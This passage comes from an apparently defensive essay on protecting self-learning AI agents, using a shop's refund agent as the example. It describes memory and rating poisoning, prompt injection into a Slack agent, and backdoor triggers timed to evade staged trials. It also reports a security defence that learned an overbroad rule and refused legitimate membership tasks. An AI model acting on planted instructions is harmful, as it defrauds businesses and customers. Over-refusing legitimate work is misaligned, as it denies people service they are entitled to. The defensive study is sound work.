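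The guarantees don't mean that the reviewer's decisions are right. If a manager approves the false refund rule, the agent will follow it as an approved rule.

An approval also covers more than a manager might expect, because it applies to an exact value and a particular tool, and the agent can reuse it later for another purpose. Suppose the manager approves a £10 refund to account A and a £500 refund to account B. The agent could later refund £500 to account A without asking, because it already has approval for both values. To prevent this, the shop would need to approve the account, amount and order together.

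Asking people to confirm only the lessons on sensitive subjects keeps the work manageable. If the agent writes 1,000 lessons a month and 30 of them concern payments, addresses or private data, checking those 30 at two minutes each takes an hour. Xu and colleagues, whose system also relies on confirmation, didn't measure whether people become careless after months of such requests.

### Separation between users, and sharing what several people approve

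Giving each customer a separate memory limits an attacker's influence to his own conversations, but it also keeps the agent from noticing that 40 customers have reported the same faulty kettle lid.

Jiang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a record becomes available to everyone after N different people or agents have approved it for a particular tool. Each identity gets one vote per record. A rejection freezes the record's promotion to shared memory and sends the dispute to a panel of later users. In a test with up to 90 agents on simulated customer-service tasks, none of the injected texts reached the shared memory. A new agent that used the shared knowledge also did significantly better on unfamiliar telecom tasks.

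This system depends on limiting how many identities an attacker can control. If he controls f of them, he needs only N − f mistaken approvals from honest reviewers, and none if f reaches N. Customers would also be poor reviewers for the refund rule, because even honest customers would benefit from instant refunds. Staff should vote on anything that costs the shop money.

A cap on contributions has the same weakness. In the main rating experiment by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker poisoned 200 rated items. If an account can contribute at most c items, he needs 200/c accounts, rounded up:

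| Maximum items per account | Accounts needed for 200 items |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 |

The stricter cap helps only if accounts are hard to get. At ten cents per fake account, 200 accounts cost $20. If the shop counts only ratings from people who have spent at least $10, the attacker also has to spend $2,000 on purchases, although he might get some of that back through returns. The cap also has to cover the whole period the training data comes from. If it allows five items per account per week, eight accounts can supply 200 items in five weeks.

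A cap can also remove more honest data than poisoned data. Suppose 1,000 honest customers have each given ten ratings, and an attacker has 200 accounts with one rating each. Without a cap, the attacker's ratings make up about 2% of the total. With a cap of one rating per account, the honest ratings fall from 10,000 to 1,000 and the attacker's share rises to about 17%. Honest ratings on the same subject may weaken an attack, so a cap might leave the shop worse off if the attacker can afford enough accounts to get around it.

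### A waiting period and a limited trial

Software teams often release a change to a small share of users first. The shop could hold each new lesson for a week and then use it in 5% of conversations. If staff normally waive the return in 1 in 20 damage complaints, and the agent in the trial waives it in 40 of its first 50 such complaints, the team will see the problem while the losses are still small.

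Waiting alone achieves little, since the records that Das and colleagues planted still worked after 100 harmless sessions. A trial also misses a backdoor if its trigger doesn't appear during the trial, and an attacker who knows the schedule can hold back his complaint until the lesson reaches everyone. Trials also delay urgent lessons, so a warning about a dangerous kettle would reach only a few customers at first.

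The experiment closest to such a trial tested new rules before a system stored them. It involved a security defence that had itself learned a harmful lesson.

### How a defence can learn to refuse honest requests

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* attacks SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which writes a security policy each time it observes a harmful trajectory. The attacker hides an instruction in outside content to add a stranger to a private Slack channel, and the agent obeys. SED correctly classifies this as harmful. It should learn to refuse membership changes that come from untrusted content, but it can drop that condition and learn that membership changes are dangerous in general.

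With clean memory, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed all 50 attempts at legitimate membership tasks. After one such poisoned episode, it completed 18. It did as well as before on unrelated tasks, and the original attack failed in all 60 attempts, so a team that tested only security would have concluded that the defence was working. Later harmless use raised the success rate on membership tasks to about 60–65%, but the bad policy stayed in memory.

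A competitor could do this to the shop by staging one obvious refund fraud. If a defence then learned to refuse all refunds for damaged goods, honest customers would be denied refunds and the shop would lose their business.

The attack works only if the agent obeys the original injection. The newer models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted it, so SED had no harmful trajectory to learn from. But SED sometimes labelled legitimate behaviour, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, which can produce an overly strict policy even without an attacker.

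The paper tests two ways to keep new policies narrow. The first shows the policy-writing model a similar request that should remain allowed. The second generates eight legitimate requests and tests whether the proposed policy would block them. If the policy is too broad, this method sends it back for rewriting, at most twice.

| Condition | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
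|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no fix | 52% | 44% |
| Similar allowed request | 82% | 72% |
| Test before storing | 88% | 60% |

The poisoned Nemotron figure differs from the 18 in 50 above because it comes from a separate batch of runs. Neither fix solved the problem, partly because the agent sometimes refused legitimate requests that the policy clearly allowed. The shop should therefore check each new policy's wording and also run the agent with the policy to see what it does.

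### Checks when the agent acts

The last limit applies when the agent is about to act. PPMF sorts actions by risk and requires a better source for riskier ones. A memory from any identified source, including a web page, can support a search for information. Navigation requires the user's own history. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require something the user has confirmed for the same target.

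Xu and colleagues adapted 3,680 web pages from an existing collection of attacks on browser agents. Two text filters let 60.9% and 68.9% of the attacks through, while PPMF stopped them all and allowed every legitimate action. These perfect scores are largely due to the test's design, because PPMF checks for a recorded confirmation, and every legitimate action had one while no attack did. The test shows that the check works, but not that a real shop would have the right confirmations on file.

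PPMF works less well when labels are missing or wrong. In a related test, with 20% of provenance labels missing, it still blocked every attack but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When 10% of risky actions carried a label that understated their risk, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. The shop therefore has to protect its labels as carefully as its payment system.

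Correcting an action is sometimes better than refusing it. *MemLineage* can replace an untrusted value with one from a trusted source, for example by paying the account on the actual bill instead of the one in an attacker's note. In 13 constructed cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, it blocked every value from the attacker and still completed nine of the actions. A simpler rule that blocked any action when untrusted material was present completed none.

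The shop could do this without tracking what influenced the agent. Its payment system can look up the order, check the date and wait for the warehouse scan, using records that the agent can't edit. A member of staff would have to approve an exception for a shattered glass jug. If the shop lets the agent waive returns on its own up to £15, an attacker can claim £15 many times, so the shop also needs a limit on the total. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their check doesn't fully cover a series of low-risk actions that together cause serious harm.

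Checks on an agent's actions don't stop planted knowledge that affects only what the agent tells people. For example, an agent that has learned to recommend one brand of kettle needs no special permission to recommend it.

### Whether information-flow labels last between sessions

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, apply it to agents. As Jiang and colleagues describe them, CaMeL plans a task separately from the untrusted data, attaches permissions to data and asks the user for confirmation where needed. FIDES labels data, hides some tool results from the planning model and has a separate model extract information in a fixed format. Both are strong defences against prompt injection within one task, but they can restrict an agent severely. The AgentDyn benchmark reports that its versions of CaMeL completed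 none of the tasks in which the next step depended on what the agent found along the way.

For continual learning, the labels also have to persist in the stored memory. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which they are lost. An agent saves a confidential financial forecast in one session, then retrieves it in a new session three days later and puts it in a report. FIDES detects that the agent is writing the report but no longer has a record of where the forecast came from. *MemLineage* makes the same criticism of FIDES, but without running it.

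Cai and colleagues built an auditor, NeuroTaint, that saves the labels with the memory. It also removes a suspicious source and checks whether the agent would still have taken the same action, which can reveal the source's influence even when none of its words appear in the result. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. But NeuroTaint examines logs afterwards, so it would find the false refund only after the agent had paid it.

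The idea behind FIDES also works with labels that last across sessions. Das and colleagues store a label with every memory, and any later session that retrieves an untrusted memory becomes untrusted too. They prove that their two-session attack can't succeed under this policy, as long as no tainted content enters memory without its label. The policy would be too strict for the shop in this form, because every customer message is untrusted, so the agent could never issue a refund. The shop would have to label individual facts, so that a customer's account of the damage didn't stop the agent from using the warehouse's record of the return.

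### Keeping safety-relevant learning in readable text

Most of these limits work only if a program can label, hold back or delete updates one at a time. This is practical for memory records and skills but not for a weight change that combines thousands of conversations. The shop therefore has good reason to keep anything that affects payments, private data or permissions in text. It could put the refund policy in a file that only staff can edit, leave refund conversations out of training, and train on the rest to improve the agent's tone and speed.

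The separation wouldn't be perfect. An agent trained to please customers may become more generous with refunds even if it never trains on a refund conversation. And text helps only if somebody reads it and spots the problem.

A team that does train weights can restrict what the training rewards. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat, in which a customer uses a paid training service to remove a model's safeguards. The service secretly mixes known harmful replies into the replies that the customer's scoring program rates. If the harmful replies score higher on average, the service turns the reward into a penalty. The shop could borrow this method by adding replies that break its refund policy to a sample that customers rate, without paying any refunds. If those replies score better than correct ones, the ratings would teach the agent the wrong policy,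 whether or not an attacker is involved. Nobody seems to have tested the method for this purpose.

Agents that learn through their weights may outcompete those that don't, which is a serious objection to relying on text. Some abilities are hard to write down, and a large text memory is useful only if the agent finds the right record. In prompt optimisation, a model reads scored examples and rewrites the agent's instructions, which keeps the result readable but so far hasn't matched training the weights. Cursor already retrains Composer every few hours, which suggests there is commercial pressure to learn through weights.

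Readable memory also has commercial advantages. Developers use it to find faults, and businesses can correct it without paying for retraining. Once companies have built tools around text memories, a replacement has to be much better to justify the cost of switching. This might keep text memories in use if the alternatives are only slightly more capable, but probably not if they are far more capable.

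The shop doesn't have to wait for the market to settle this, because its payment system can require the warehouse scan however the agent learns.
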